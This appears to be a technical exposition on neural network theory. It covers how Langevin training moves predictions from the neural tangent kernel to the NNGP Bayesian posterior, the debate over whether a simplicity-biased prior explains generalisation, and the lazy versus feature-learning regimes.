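The kernel of a trained network already depends on the labels, so conditioning a Gaussian process with that kernel on the same labels uses the data twice, and the result is not strictly a posterior. The error bars also depend on when training stops. In Elmer and colleagues' study, the last 4,900 passes through the data barely changed the central curve but narrowed the error bars in the region without data. They took all their kernels from a single network, so their error bars do not include variation between random initialisations.

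## Training with noise: from the tangent-kernel prediction to the Bayesian one

Gradient descent on all the layers of a wide network produces the NTK's mean prediction, with a spread that matches no Bayesian posterior. If random noise and weight decay are added to this training, each network becomes, after a long enough time, a sample from the Bayesian posterior with the NNGP kernel K. When the noise is weak, the networks reach the NTK prediction first and the Bayesian one much later. *Connecting NTK and NNGP* (Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2025) derives how the prediction changes from the first to the second over the whole of training, at infinite width.

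### Langevin dynamics and where it ends

Langevin dynamics is gradient flow with weight decay and white noise:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − (T/σ²)θ + √(2T) ξ(t).

Here ξ(t) is standard white noise, independent for each weight, and the temperature T sets the strength of the noise. The weights start with variance σ₀², as in ordinary training. A separate variance, σ², sets the strength of the weight decay and is also the variance of the Bayesian prior.

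The role of σ² is easiest to see for a single weight with the loss switched off. The noise adds variance at the rate 2T, and the decay removes it at the rate 2T/σ² times the current variance. The two rates balance when the variance is σ². At time t it is

v(t) = σ² + (σ₀² − σ²)e^(−2Tt/σ²),

so the initial variance stops mattering after a time of order σ²/T.

With the loss switched on, let E(θ) = L(θ) + T‖θ‖²/(2σ²), and let p(θ) be the probability density of the weights. The deterministic forces carry probability downhill at the rate p∇E, while the noise spreads it out at the rate T∇p. These flows cancel when p is proportional to exp(−E/T), which equals

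exp(−L(θ)/T) · exp(−‖θ‖²/(2σ²)).

Since L is half the sum of squared errors, the first factor is the likelihood of the labels under Gaussian noise of variance T. The second factor is a Gaussian prior with variance σ² on every weight. The long-run distribution is therefore the Bayesian posterior, at any width. In this posterior, T is the variance of the assumed label noise, although in training it sets the strength of the noise on the weights.

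At infinite width, the mean prediction of this posterior is

k(x)ᵀ(K + (T/σ²)I)⁻¹y,

where K is the average product of the last hidden layer's activations when the weights have variance σ². The output weights multiply it by another σ², so the prior covariance of the outputs is σ²K.

Weight decay alone would drive the output of a wide network to zero. The noise prevents this by replacing the randomness that the decay removes.

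### A kernel that connects two times

The long-run distribution gives no information about the path towards it. To find the path, Avidan and colleagues use the fact that at infinite width the labels move each weight by an amount of order 1/√n, while the noise moves it by an amount of order one. The random motion of the weights is therefore almost the same as it would be with the loss switched off. They use this motion to define a kernel with two time arguments, the Neural Dynamical Kernel:

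D(t, t′; x, x′) = e^(−T|t − t′|/σ²) · E[∇f_t(x)·∇f_t′(x′)].

The expectation is over the weights' random motion without the loss, and f_t is the network's function at time t. The mean output then satisfies

f(t, x) = ∫₀ᵗ Σᵢ D(t, t′; x, xᵢ) (yᵢ − f(t′, xᵢ)) dt′.

An error on example i at the earlier time t′ pushes the weights along the gradient at that time. By time t, weight decay has shrunk the push by the exponential factor. The remaining push changes the output at x according to how well the old gradient aligns with the current one.

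At equal times the exponential factor is 1, and D is the NTK for weights of variance v(t). At t = t′ = 0, D is the NTK at initialisation. For unequal times, D obeys a layer-by-layer recursion like the one for the NTK, with extra factors for the decay and the changing weights.

In the running example, with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, inputs of length 1, and σ₀ = σ = 1, D has a simple form. The values of a weight at times t and t′ have correlation q = e^(−T(t − t′)), so a neuron's inputs at the two times have correlation qρ instead of ρ. The output weights contribute qK(qρ), where the factor q comes from the decay. The hidden weights contribute q²ρK̇(qρ), with one factor of q from the decay and another from the drift of the output weights. The sum is

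D = qΘ(qρ).

For two inputs 60 degrees apart, D is 0.942 at equal times and 0.30 when the times are far enough apart that q = 0.5.

### Why the time average is the NNGP kernel

The central result of Avidan and colleagues is the identity

(T/σ²) ∫₀ᵗ D(t, t′; x, x′) dt′ → K(x, x′)  as t → ∞.

In the example it follows by substituting q for t′, which turns the left side into the integral of Θ(qρ) over q from 0 to 1. The integrand is K(qρ) + qρK̇(qρ). Since K̇ is the derivative of K, this is the derivative of qK(qρ) with respect to q, so the integral is K(ρ).

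In the kernels' power series, the term in ρᵏ is k + 1 times as large in Θ as in K. In D, this term shrinks in proportion to qᵏ⁺¹ as the two times move apart, and averaging over time divides it by exactly k + 1. The drift of the hidden weights therefore erases what gradient descent learned about rapidly varying functions faster than what it learned about smooth ones.

Avidan and colleagues prove the identity for any depth by induction over the layers. Let C(t, t′) be the covariance between the outputs at times t and t′ with the loss switched off. Long after the start, D is 1/T times the derivative of C with respect to t′. Integrating D over t′ gives C(t, t)/T, which is σ²K/T. Physicists call this kind of relation a fluctuation-dissipation theorem because it links a system's response to a push with the random fluctuations it has without the push.

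Once the mean output f on the training set stops changing, the integral equation becomes f = (σ²/T)K(y − f). Its solution is the Bayesian prediction, f = K(K + (T/σ²)I)⁻¹y. In the running example, with a single training example labelled 1, the remaining error is T/(1 + T). When T = 0.01, an error of about 0.01 is enough to keep the output constant, because its effect accumulates over a time of order 100.

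### The fast phase and the slow phase

When T is small, the noise and the decay are initially negligible compared with the force from the loss, which is of order one. This fast phase is too short for D to change from the NTK at initialisation, so the mean output follows the noise-free formula and approaches Θ(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹y. The spread between networks is the same as in the ordinary trained ensemble.

Once the training error has fallen to order T, all three forces are of similar size. The weights then wander among settings that fit the labels almost perfectly, and the network's predictions on other inputs change over a time of order σ²/T. At the end of this slow phase, those predictions have the mean and variance of the NNGP posterior.

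In the example with σ₀ = σ = 1 and T = 0.01, the error on the single training example falls to 1% of its initial value by t = 2.3, while the correlation time of the weights is 100. The next table shows how the mean prediction at 60 degrees changes during the slow phase when T is very small. The last column uses σ₀ = 0.1.

| Time since the start of the slow phase | σ₀ = 1, σ = 1 | σ₀ = 0.1, σ = 1 |
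|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.3/T | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 1/T | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 3/T | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| much longer | 0.61 | 0.61 |

With equal variances, the prediction rises steadily from the NTK value to the NNGP value. With the smaller initial variance, it overshoots the NNGP value by a wide margin and then comes back.

The dependence on the initial weights also disappears. With σ₀ = σ = 1, a network's output at 60 degrees still has a correlation of 0.89 with its output before training when the fast phase ends. Avidan and colleagues show that this correlation persists indefinitely without noise but goes to zero in the slow phase of training with noise.

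If only the output weights train, or if the network is linear and has no biases, K and Θ give the same mean prediction, so only the covariance changes after the fast phase. In a linear network with l hidden layers, the covariance at equal times is v(t)ˡ⁺¹ times a fixed function of the inputs. The networks' predictions therefore spread out during the slow phase if σ is larger than σ₀, and move closer together if it is smaller.

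In the slow phase, the weights end up far from their initial values, so training is not lazy in the sense of the linearisation theorem. Each hidden neuron eventually responds to quite different inputs from those it responded to at first. But the similarities between inputs, averaged over all the neurons, still depend only on the variance of the weights, so learning does not adapt them to the task. Avidan and colleagues relate this to representational drift, in which the activity of individual neurons in the brain changes over weeks while behaviour stays the same.

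The output stays correct only because the small remaining gradient keeps realigning the output weights with the drifting hidden neurons. To show this, Avidan and colleagues froze the output weights after training and let the hidden weights drift with the loss switched off. They calculated the effect for infinitely wide ReLU networks trained to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. For 4 and 9, accuracy fell to chance. For 0 and 1, it settled at 90%, because the average activation of a ReLU neuron depends on the length of the input vector, and the images of 0 and 1 differ in length.

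### What the slow phase does to accuracy

Avidan and colleagues solved the equations for the mean prediction of networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of small T. They used 1,000 training images and 2,000 test images from two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and frogs. The accuracies are those of the mean prediction, which corresponds to a very large ensemble.

With the error function as the activation, the result depended on the two variances:

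- With a small σ₀ and a large σ, accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher at the end of the slow phase than at its start.
- With a large σ₀ and a small σ, it was about 12 points lower.

The error function is nearly linear near zero and flat far from it. With small weights, the neurons stay in the linear part, and the network can do little more than linear regression. Large weights make each neuron behave like a step function. For inputs of length 1 and a single training example labelled 1, the NNGP prediction at 60 degrees from that example is 0.50 for σ = 0.1, the same as for a linear kernel, and 0.35 for σ = 10. The fast phase uses the kernel for variance σ₀² and the slow phase ends with the kernel for σ², so the phase with the larger weights did better in both cases.

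These differences of 10 and 12 points are therefore weak evidence about the NTK and the NNGP themselves. Most of the change probably comes from the weight variance, which a fair comparison would tune separately for each kernel.

With ReLU, changing the variances does not change the prediction at the start or end of the slow phase. Multiplying all the weights by a constant only rescales the output of a ReLU network, so a different σ₀ or σ multiplies the whole kernel by a constant, which cancels out of a prediction without label noise. How the prediction moves between the start and end still depends on the ratio of σ to σ₀. Avidan and colleagues found that performance converged steadily to its final value when σ₀ was large and σ was small, but changed direction along the way when σ₀ was small and σ was large.

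The example with σ₀ = 0.1 and σ = 1 shows how this happens. By time 0.05/T, the variance of the hidden weights has grown tenfold, and their correlation with their initial values has fallen to 0.29, compared with 0.95 if σ₀ were 1. Weight decay has removed only 5% of what the output weights learned in the fast phase, and those weights now act on hidden neurons that are larger and mostly different. ReLU activations are never negative, so a change in the output weights that raised the output at the training example tends to raise it at every input. This shared increase grows with the hidden weights. The remaining gradient keeps the output correct at the training example but has less effect on inputs further away, so their predictions become too high. The overshoot disappears only as weight decay removes what the output weights learned in the fast phase, which takes a time of order 1/T.

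The two ends of the path depend on kernels at equal times, where the scale of the weights cancels. Along the way, the prediction depends on kernels between different times, whose shape changes with the ratio of σ to σ₀.

Avidan and colleagues also trained 100 finite networks, each with 10,000 hidden neurons, on 400 airplane and frog images at T = 0.0001. The test loss dropped quickly, then changed slowly and randomly for a long time. To test the theory quantitatively, they trained 5,000 networks of width 1,000 on ten images of handwritten digits, and the networks' average output on a test image closely followed the prediction. Ten training examples are far fewer than the width, so this is weak evidence about datasets of ordinary size.

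### Other derivations

Cohen and colleagues had earlier connected Langevin dynamics to the NNGP, rederiving a result that was already in the literature. They start from the long-run distribution over weights and add up the probability of all the weight settings that compute the same function. The loss depends on the weights only through this function, so the probability of a function f is proportional to

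P₀(f) · exp(−L(f)/T),

where P₀ is the distribution of functions that the noise and weight decay produce without any data. This holds for other loss functions too, and for finite networks, although P₀ is then no longer Gaussian. At infinite width P₀ is the Gaussian process with the NNGP kernel, and the variances in it come from the training settings instead of the initialisation.

They compare the result to an elastic membrane that springs attach to the training labels. Lower noise makes the springs stiffer, and the architecture determines how the membrane bends between the labels. Their argument covers only the final state. They treat the NTK as the outcome of a separate training method without noise or weight decay, whereas Avidan and colleagues obtain both kernels from one process.

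In *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) rederive the integral equation for the mean output using a different technique from physics. Their version, for networks with one hidden layer, also reduces to the NTK prediction at early times and the NNGP prediction at late times.

A more recent proposal uses no noise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Kernel for Neural Network Learning*, add a constant pull along the initial weights θ₀ to gradient descent:

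dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − λθ₀.

From this they derive the Unified Neural Kernel, an inner product of gradients at time t multiplied by a factor that decays exponentially with λt. It equals the NTK when t = 0 or λ = 0, and they state that it converges to the NNGP kernel as t goes to infinity. A more general version replaces θ₀ with the weights at some earlier time.

The second limit is doubtful. The proof assumes that the variance of the weights stays bounded, and in that case the exponential factor goes to zero, and so does the kernel. The proof sketch gets a multiple of the NNGP kernel only by integrating over time, as Avidan and colleagues do, which does not show that the kernel itself converges to the NNGP. The training rule also has no equilibrium. Without the loss, its solution is θ = (1 − λt)θ₀, so the weights shrink to zero and then grow without limit in the opposite direction. This rule does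 not make the weights independent of their starting values, whereas the noise in Langevin dynamics does.

Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of networks on handwritten digits, not the limit of the kernel, so their experiments do not settle the matter. When they chose λ at each step from a fine grid, training accuracy after ten epochs was 98.98%, compared with 98.75% for the baseline. The baseline's figures are nearly identical to the fine grid's from one epoch earlier, so most of this advantage looks like a difference in when they recorded the accuracy. A grid with larger values of λ reached 99.39%.

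### Which limit applies to real training

After the width has gone to infinity, the prediction depends on the order of the two remaining limits. If T goes to zero first and then t to infinity, the mean output is the NTK prediction. If t goes to infinity first and then T to zero, the mean output is the noise-free NNGP prediction.

Seroussi, Alemi and colleagues (2023), in *Speed Limits for Deep Learning*, found a similar effect in linear regression. They calculated a lower bound on the time that Langevin dynamics needs to get from the initial distribution of the weights to the final one. If the noise is fixed, this bound goes to zero as the number of weights grows, because the two distributions become almost the same. Without noise, the bound stays positive.

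No real training run reaches either limit. The result depends on how long training lasts compared with σ²/T, which is 1 divided by the weight decay coefficient. In the simulation of 100 networks, T was 0.0001, σ was 1 and the learning rate was 0.1, so a training time of σ²/T took 100,000 steps. Avidan and colleagues ran 300,000 steps on the full training set of 400 images. With noise and decay this weak, a run that stops soon after fitting the labels ends close to the NTK prediction. Ringel and colleagues note that some networks perform better at a finite time than in their final state, and the case in which the slow phase lowered accuracy by 12 points is an example.

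The two phases may also overlap, because label components with small NTK eigenvalues take a long time to fit and large datasets have many of them. For 100 evenly spaced inputs on a circle, the error in the frequency-20 wave does not fall to 1% until t = 90 under Θ. With T = 0.01 and σ = 1, the weights have drifted substantially by then, so the mean output never reaches the NTK prediction.

It is also unclear how quickly finite networks reach the long-run distribution. Cohen and colleagues consider it unrealistic for every property of the weights to reach it, but they expect the mean outputs to do so sooner and cite numerical support. Ringel and colleagues report that, in practice, outputs settle about as quickly as the loss does. That cannot hold when T is very small, because the training loss is then flat throughout the slow phase. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a network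 has become a posterior sample.

The greatest difference from ordinary training is the noise. The noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from computing each step on a random batch of examples. Avidan and colleagues only speculate that their results extend to this noise, and Cohen and colleagues describe white noise as a rough imitation of it. With the squared loss, example i contributes (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ) to the gradient, so batch noise pushes the weights only along the gradients ∇f(xᵢ) and vanishes once the network fits every label. White noise pushes the weights in every direction and continues even after the network fits the labels.

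In a wide network that follows its linearisation, stochastic gradient descent without weight decay that fits every label ends at the same function as full-batch gradient descent from the same initial weights. The function therefore still depends on those weights, and training never enters the slow phase. Adding weight decay does not produce a sample from the NNGP posterior either, because batch noise does not replace the randomness that the decay removes. To get such a sample, the training procedure has to deliberately add noise to all the weights.

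## Does the prior over functions explain generalisation?

Ordinary training adds no such noise, and at infinite width gradient descent on all the layers does not sample from a Bayesian posterior. A group of researchers at Oxford argues that real networks come close enough to doing so that the difference matters little. On their account, a network with random weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one, and training mostly finds the functions that random weights would produce most often among those that fit the data. These functions generalise well because the patterns in real data tend to be simple. They attribute generalisation mostly to the prior, and think the optimiser mainly helps by finding a fit quickly.

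The account addresses the old puzzle of why large networks generalise. A large network can fit images with random labels, so a limit on what it can represent can't explain why it generalises when the labels are correct. Far more of the functions that fit the training data generalise badly than well, so something must favour those that generalise well.

The argument has two premises. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) that the prior strongly favours simple functions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds each function with about the probability that the Bayesian posterior assigns to it.

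### Random networks mostly compute simple functions

The simplest case is a perceptron, a single neuron that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. Mingard and others proved in 2019 that a random perceptron without a bias is equally likely to output 1 on any possible number of input patterns. Seven binary inputs give 128 patterns, and the all-zero pattern always gives 0, so the number of 1s ranges from 0 to 127. A random perceptron therefore outputs 0 on every pattern with probability 1/128, compared with 2⁻¹²⁸ for a function drawn uniformly from all 2¹²⁸ possible functions.

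Valle Pérez and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on a ReLU network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. This network can express almost all of these functions. They sampled up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(128 ln 2 · r), which gives about 1.1% for the most common one. The average probability over all the functions is 3 × 10⁻³⁹. If the formula holds down to the rarest functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of this size can check only the first eight or so.

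To measure complexity, they used a standard compression method on the list of 128 outputs. All the high-probability functions compressed well. This agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the function f, the length of the shortest program that produces it, and a and b do not depend on f. (K(f) has nothing to do with the NNGP kernel K.) The bound only limits how probable a complex function can be. A uniform distribution also satisfies it, so the evidence that networks are biased has to come from experiments or from direct calculation.

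The NNGP kernel gives the correlation c between a random wide network's outputs on two inputs. If the network classifies inputs by the sign of its output, it gives both the same label with probability ½ + arcsin(c)/π. For perpendicular inputs and the ReLU kernel of the running example, this probability is 0.60 with one hidden layer and 0.84 with ten. Deep random networks therefore tend to give the same label to nearly all inputs.

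A bias towards simplicity helps only if the target is simple too. Valle Pérez and colleagues quantified this with a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average error of a randomly chosen predictor. Let P(S) be the probability that a random network labels all m training examples correctly. For networks drawn from the posterior, the expected error is at most about 1 − P(S)^(1/m), plus a correction that shrinks as m grows. If every labelling is equally likely, P(S) = 2⁻ᵐ and the bound is 50%, no better than guessing between two classes. If P(S) = 0.9ᵐ, the bound is 10%. They estimated P(S) with the NNGP, and the bounds were fairly tight and followed the true error on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

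The bound applies to posterior samples, but their networks were trained with SGD, so they assumed that SGD samples the weight settings with zero training error "close to uniformly".

### Comparing training runs with the posterior

Mingard and colleagues tested this assumption in a 2020 study by counting functions. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images. They repeated the training a million times from new random weights, stopping each run after the first pass through the data at which the network labelled every training image correctly. They recorded each trained network's labels on 100 test images, and treated two networks as the same function if all 100 labels agreed. About 1.3 × 10³⁰ such functions are possible, of which only about 167,000 make three errors or fewer.

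The posterior is harder to sample because random weights would almost never fit 10,000 labels, so Mingard and colleagues used the NNGP instead. They treated the two classes as the numbers −1 and 1, drew a million samples from the Gaussian process posterior on the test images, and kept only the signs.

The two distributions were very similar. The same few tens of functions held 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for each of these functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten, a small difference given that the average function has probability 10⁻³⁰. The first row of the table gives the totals, counting a function as shared if it appeared in both samples.

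| Training labels | Error, NNGP | Error, SGD | Probability on shared functions, NNGP | Probability on shared functions, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.61% | 1.88% | 99.96% | 97.70% |
| 20% randomised | 5.80% | 13.4% | 99.3% | 24.3% |

A correlation also appeared with convolutional networks on images of clothing, with a recurrent network on film reviews, on a small dataset of radar measurements, and with four other optimisers. The correlation was weaker with the cross-entropy loss, which requires a further approximation to the posterior. Adding a pooling layer to the convolutional network raised the probability of its best function under both methods, as expected if architecture acts through the prior.

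Mingard and colleagues explain the match by the volume each function occupies in weight space, which is the function's prior probability. If these volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, a search from a random starting point will probably reach one of the large regions first, even if its path doesn't resemble random sampling. They compare this to evolution, where the RNA shapes found in nature are largely the ones that random sequences most often fold into.

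They also mention the link between SGD and Langevin dynamics, but warn that it may hold only over prohibitively long times. Huang and Deng add that SGD's noise depends on direction and on the weights, so training need not have an equilibrium distribution.

### Where the agreement breaks down

The volume argument requires a strong bias, so the match between SGD and the posterior should weaken when the bias does. To test this, Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels and used 50 test images. SGD still found nearly all the functions that the posterior favours (second row of the table). But about three quarters of the training runs ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample, and their average error was more than twice as high. Many real datasets contain wrong labels, so this limits the claim in practice.

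The optimiser's settings matter on clean data too. With the Adam optimiser and cross-entropy loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Making the learning rate four times as large then reduced the error to 2.14%. With the squared loss, larger batches lowered the error. The posterior does not depend on the batch size or the learning rate, so the prior cannot explain these changes.

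The more puzzling result is that the NNGP posterior matched SGD better than samples based on the NTK did. Infinitely wide networks with all layers trained should follow a distribution that depends on Θ as well as K, so the NTK samples should have been the closer match. Ten million NTK samples missed functions that held about 34% of SGD's probability, and they concentrated heavily on a single function with two errors.

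Mingard and colleagues suspected that the discrepancy came from the infinitesimal learning rate that the NTK assumes. The stopping rule might also explain it. Training stopped once the networks classified every training image correctly, probably before the squared error reached zero, and partly trained networks keep more of their random initial functions. The networks also had far fewer neurons per layer than training images, so their kernels may have changed during training. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

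### Changing the prior

A correlation between prior and outcome does not show that the prior causes good generalisation. The natural test is to change the prior, but in ReLU networks the bias towards simplicity barely changes with the variance of the initial weights. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) instead used tanh networks, whose bias weakens as larger initial weights push them into the chaotic phase.

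Their main idea is a counting argument. The number of functions with complexity K(f) grows like 2 to the power K(f), so a learner without any bias nearly always picks a complex one. The prior of a tanh network with weights of standard deviation 1 falls at about the same rate, and the two effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. A slightly weaker bias would not cancel the growth. If the prior fell only as 2^(−0.9K(f)), the functions of complexity 120 together would be about 1,000 times as probable as those of complexity 20. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but random networks mostly compute complex ones.

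They trained 1,000 networks of each kind on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors on simple targets, but both kinds did badly on very complex ones. Multiplying the prior over complexity by the chance that a function of that complexity fits the training data also predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions well. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger initial weights and greater depth likewise raised the error of tanh networks.

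This experiment avoids one weakness of the 2020 study, whose posterior came from a Gaussian process. Its prior came from directly sampling networks only 40 neurons wide. The experiment is less decisive about the optimiser's role, because larger initial weights change the function at which training starts as well as both kernels. Gradient descent in a wide network leaves part of that initial function in place, so a theory that gave the optimiser a large role would also predict worse generalisation when the initial function is rough.

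### Removing the optimiser

If the optimiser contributes little to generalisation, it should be possible to do without it. Guess and Check does this by drawing random weights until a network fits the training set, and the volume hypothesis holds that such networks generalise about as well as trained ones. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the first experiments supported this, at least on very simple tasks. Harder tasks are out of reach because the number of guesses grows exponentially with the size of the training set. If a random network fits m examples with probability P(S) = 0.9ᵐ, 100 examples take about 38,000 guesses and 1,000 examples take more than 10⁴⁵. Simple targets need far fewer guesses because, as *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes, they have a comparatively large share of the prior's probability.

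*Deep lifts* (2026) describes a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that randomly sampled networks generalise when the labels are noiseless and a network of the right kind could have produced them. Harel and colleagues extended the analysis to noisy labels, but only for networks with binary weights. *Deep lifts* studies deep networks with continuous weights and label noise.

Other results suggest that the optimiser helps explain generalisation. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, in which a product of weight matrices has to match observations of an unknown matrix. They proved that Guess and Check generalises worse as width grows, until gradient descent is better, and that it improves with depth.

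The Gaussian limit shows why width can hurt generalisation. Suppose the task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix using a product of two random factors with inner dimension n. As n grows, the entries of the product become independent Gaussians, so fitting the known entries gives no information about the missing ones. Θ is also zero between different entries, so gradient descent in the lazy regime cannot learn the missing entries either. It has to change the factors substantially to succeed, so the infinite-width prior explains none of the generalisation in this problem.

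### How much the agreement proves

The infinite-width theory raises an objection, because noiseless training of all the layers leads to Θ, not K. According to the 2020 study, the NTK's linearisation can be used to prove that gradient descent samples from the posterior, but for nonlinear networks this holds only when just the output weights are trained. The best reply is that the difference is usually small. In high dimensions the two kernels have similar eigenvalues for the functions that can be learned from a realistic dataset, and keeping only the signs of the outputs hides even more of the difference. The reply is reasonable, but it also means that close agreement on MNIST is not evidence for which kernel describes training.

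The agreement may also be less detailed than it looks. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly a product of one number per image. If ten of the 100 test images are hard and the rest are easy, ten numbers determine the probabilities of all 1,024 ways to label the hard ones. A plot with hundreds of functions close to the diagonal would then mostly show that the same ten digits are hard for both methods, which might well be true of two quite different learners with the same architecture. A larger test set would be a stricter test, but doubling its size roughly squares the number of training runs required.

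Even so, both methods avoid almost all of the 10³⁰ available functions, and that does need an explanation. Mingard and colleagues distinguish this first-order question, why large networks generalise at all, from the second-order question of what makes one network better than another, and they claim to answer only the first.

The published *Peer Review File* shows that the referees of the 2025 paper disagreed about whether this was enough. One objected that nobody uses a network with seven binary inputs. The researchers replied that physicists learned about magnetism from equally simplified models, and they added an experiment with 128 binary inputs, in which a standard network still generalised on simple targets and failed on complex ones. Another referee thought kernel theory had already answered the first-order question for wide networks. The researchers replied that the eigenvalue formulas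 give the error for a particular target but do not explain why real targets line up with the eigenfunctions that have large eigenvalues.

Explaining generalisation by a preference for simple functions also requires an assumption about real targets. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* observes that volume alone does not explain generalisation, because whether a function generalises well depends on the target. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the established result for linear models and kernel machines is a preference for solutions with a small norm, and that interpreting this as a preference for simplicity is a further step. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several notions of simplicity in the literature that are not equivalent. For example, the function cos 20θ on the circle has a very short description, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low,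 but under both kernels its eigenvalue is tiny and its norm is large, so it is one of the harder functions to learn.

### Can a theory without learned features be enough?

The remaining disagreement is about what a theory of generalisation has to explain. Critics of kernel limits point out that the hidden neurons of trained image classifiers come to detect curves or dogs' noses, whereas in the lazy regime hidden neurons barely change. Training on one task also often helps a network learn a related one, even with a new output layer, which requires useful changes in the hidden layers. Those changes probably help with the first task too.

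Defenders answer that a theory of generalisation does not need to describe the network's internal parts. Bayesian inference with some prior would be a useful account of generalisation if it made the same predictions as trained networks. Learned features might be the way an efficient algorithm approximates that inference. When finite networks beat the NTK, they may simply have a slightly better implicit prior.

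The defenders' argument is logically valid, but it needs a prior that makes the right predictions, and the fixed kernels often do not provide one. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, weight decay and early stopping removed more than a third of a flattened convolutional network's errors and made it much more accurate than both kernels. This is a second-order effect on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but it is a large improvement in practice. The 2025 paper concedes that SGD probably enables feature learning, and that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser introduces.

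Feature learning does not by itself refute the claim that the prior explains generalisation, because Bayesian inference in a finite network also adapts the hidden representations to the labels. The NNGP estimate of the posterior omits this adaptation.

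## When the kernel itself is learned

The NNGP estimate leaves out this adaptation because the network's output is scaled by 1/√n. In what is called the lazy regime, this scaling also keeps the hidden layers almost fixed during gradient descent, so K and Θ keep their initial values. In the rich regime, the hidden representations adapt to the task even at infinite width. The trained network can still follow a kernel regression formula, but the kernel then depends on the labels.

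### How the output scale decides the regime

Write the network with one hidden layer as

f(x) = (1/(γ√n)) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x),

and multiply the learning rate by γ². The NTK parametrisation is the case γ = 1. A larger γ makes the gradients smaller by the factor γ, and the learning rate compensates, so the output starts to move at the same speed as before and the initial kernel is still Θ. The weights have to do more work, however, because the sum over neurons must become γ times as large to produce the same output.

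In the running example, with one training input x₁ labelled 1, each output weight moves by about γφ(wⱼ·x₁)/(2√n). At γ = 1 this movement vanishes as the width grows. If γ = γ₀√n, where γ₀ is a constant, the movement is about γ₀φ(wⱼ·x₁)/2 at every width. At γ₀ = 1 that is roughly half the weight's initial size. The first-order calculation is inaccurate for movements this large, but it gives the right dependence on n. The constant γ₀ is called the feature learning strength, and the lazy regime returns as γ₀ goes to zero.

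The larger γ also shrinks the random initial function, whose variance becomes K/(γ₀²n). At infinite width the initial function vanishes, and networks trained from different initial weights all end at the same function. The networks in a deep ensemble then make different predictions only because their width is finite.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach pointed out in 2018 that laziness comes from the scale of the output and does not require a wide network. If the initial output is subtracted, making γ very small puts any differentiable model in the lazy regime. A network of 100 neurons with γ = 0.01 fits the example above by moving its output weights by about 0.0005. Chizat and his colleagues also found that convolutional networks for images became less accurate when trained this way and concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning.

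With several hidden layers, each layer's initial weights and learning rate need their own scale. Yang and Hu classified the possible choices in 2020 and proved that under every stable scaling with a nontrivial limit, the network either trains like a fixed kernel or learns features, but not both. Their maximal update parametrisation, or μP, is the scaling under which the activations in every hidden layer change by order one. Each weight between two hidden layers then moves by order 1/√n, compared with 1/n in the NTK parametrisation, and the effects of the n weight changes entering a neuron add up to a change that does not vanish as n grows.

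One of their tests was word2vec, which learns a vector for each word by predicting which words occur near one another. The hidden layer holds the word vectors, so in the NTK limit they stay at their random initial values and are useless. The μP limit learns useful ones, and finite networks approached its performance from below as they became wider. Yang and others later showed that the best learning rate for a small μP network is close to the best for a much larger one. They used this to tune a language model with 6.7 billion parameters by experimenting on one with 40 million.

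*Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in an Analytically Solvable Model* solves the training of a linear network with one hidden layer exactly, at any width. The solution shows how the lazy and rich phases depend on the width and on each layer's initialisation and learning rate, as well as on the output scale.

### A target with one hidden direction

A fixed kernel needs about dᵏ examples to learn a polynomial of degree k in d dimensions, even if the polynomial depends on a single direction. Take standard Gaussian inputs in 100 dimensions and the target

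y = z + (z³ − 3z)/√6,  with z = w*·x,

where w* is an unknown vector of length 1. The linear and cubic parts each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Gaussian inputs in 100 dimensions all have nearly the same length, so the results for the sphere apply approximately. There are 171,600 harmonics of degree 3, and with 10,000 examples neither K nor Θ can recover more than 5.8% of the cubic part. The error is therefore at least 0.89, almost all of the cubic part's variance.

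The direction w* is much easier to find. The average of yᵢxᵢ over the training set has expected value w*, because the cubic part is uncorrelated with z. Each of the 99 perpendicular directions adds noise of variance 2/m, so with m = 10,000 the estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with w*. Fitting a cubic polynomial to the projection of x on this estimate requires only four more coefficients and leaves an error of about 0.08. With 1,000 examples the error is about 0.58, which is lower than the kernels' error with ten times as many examples.

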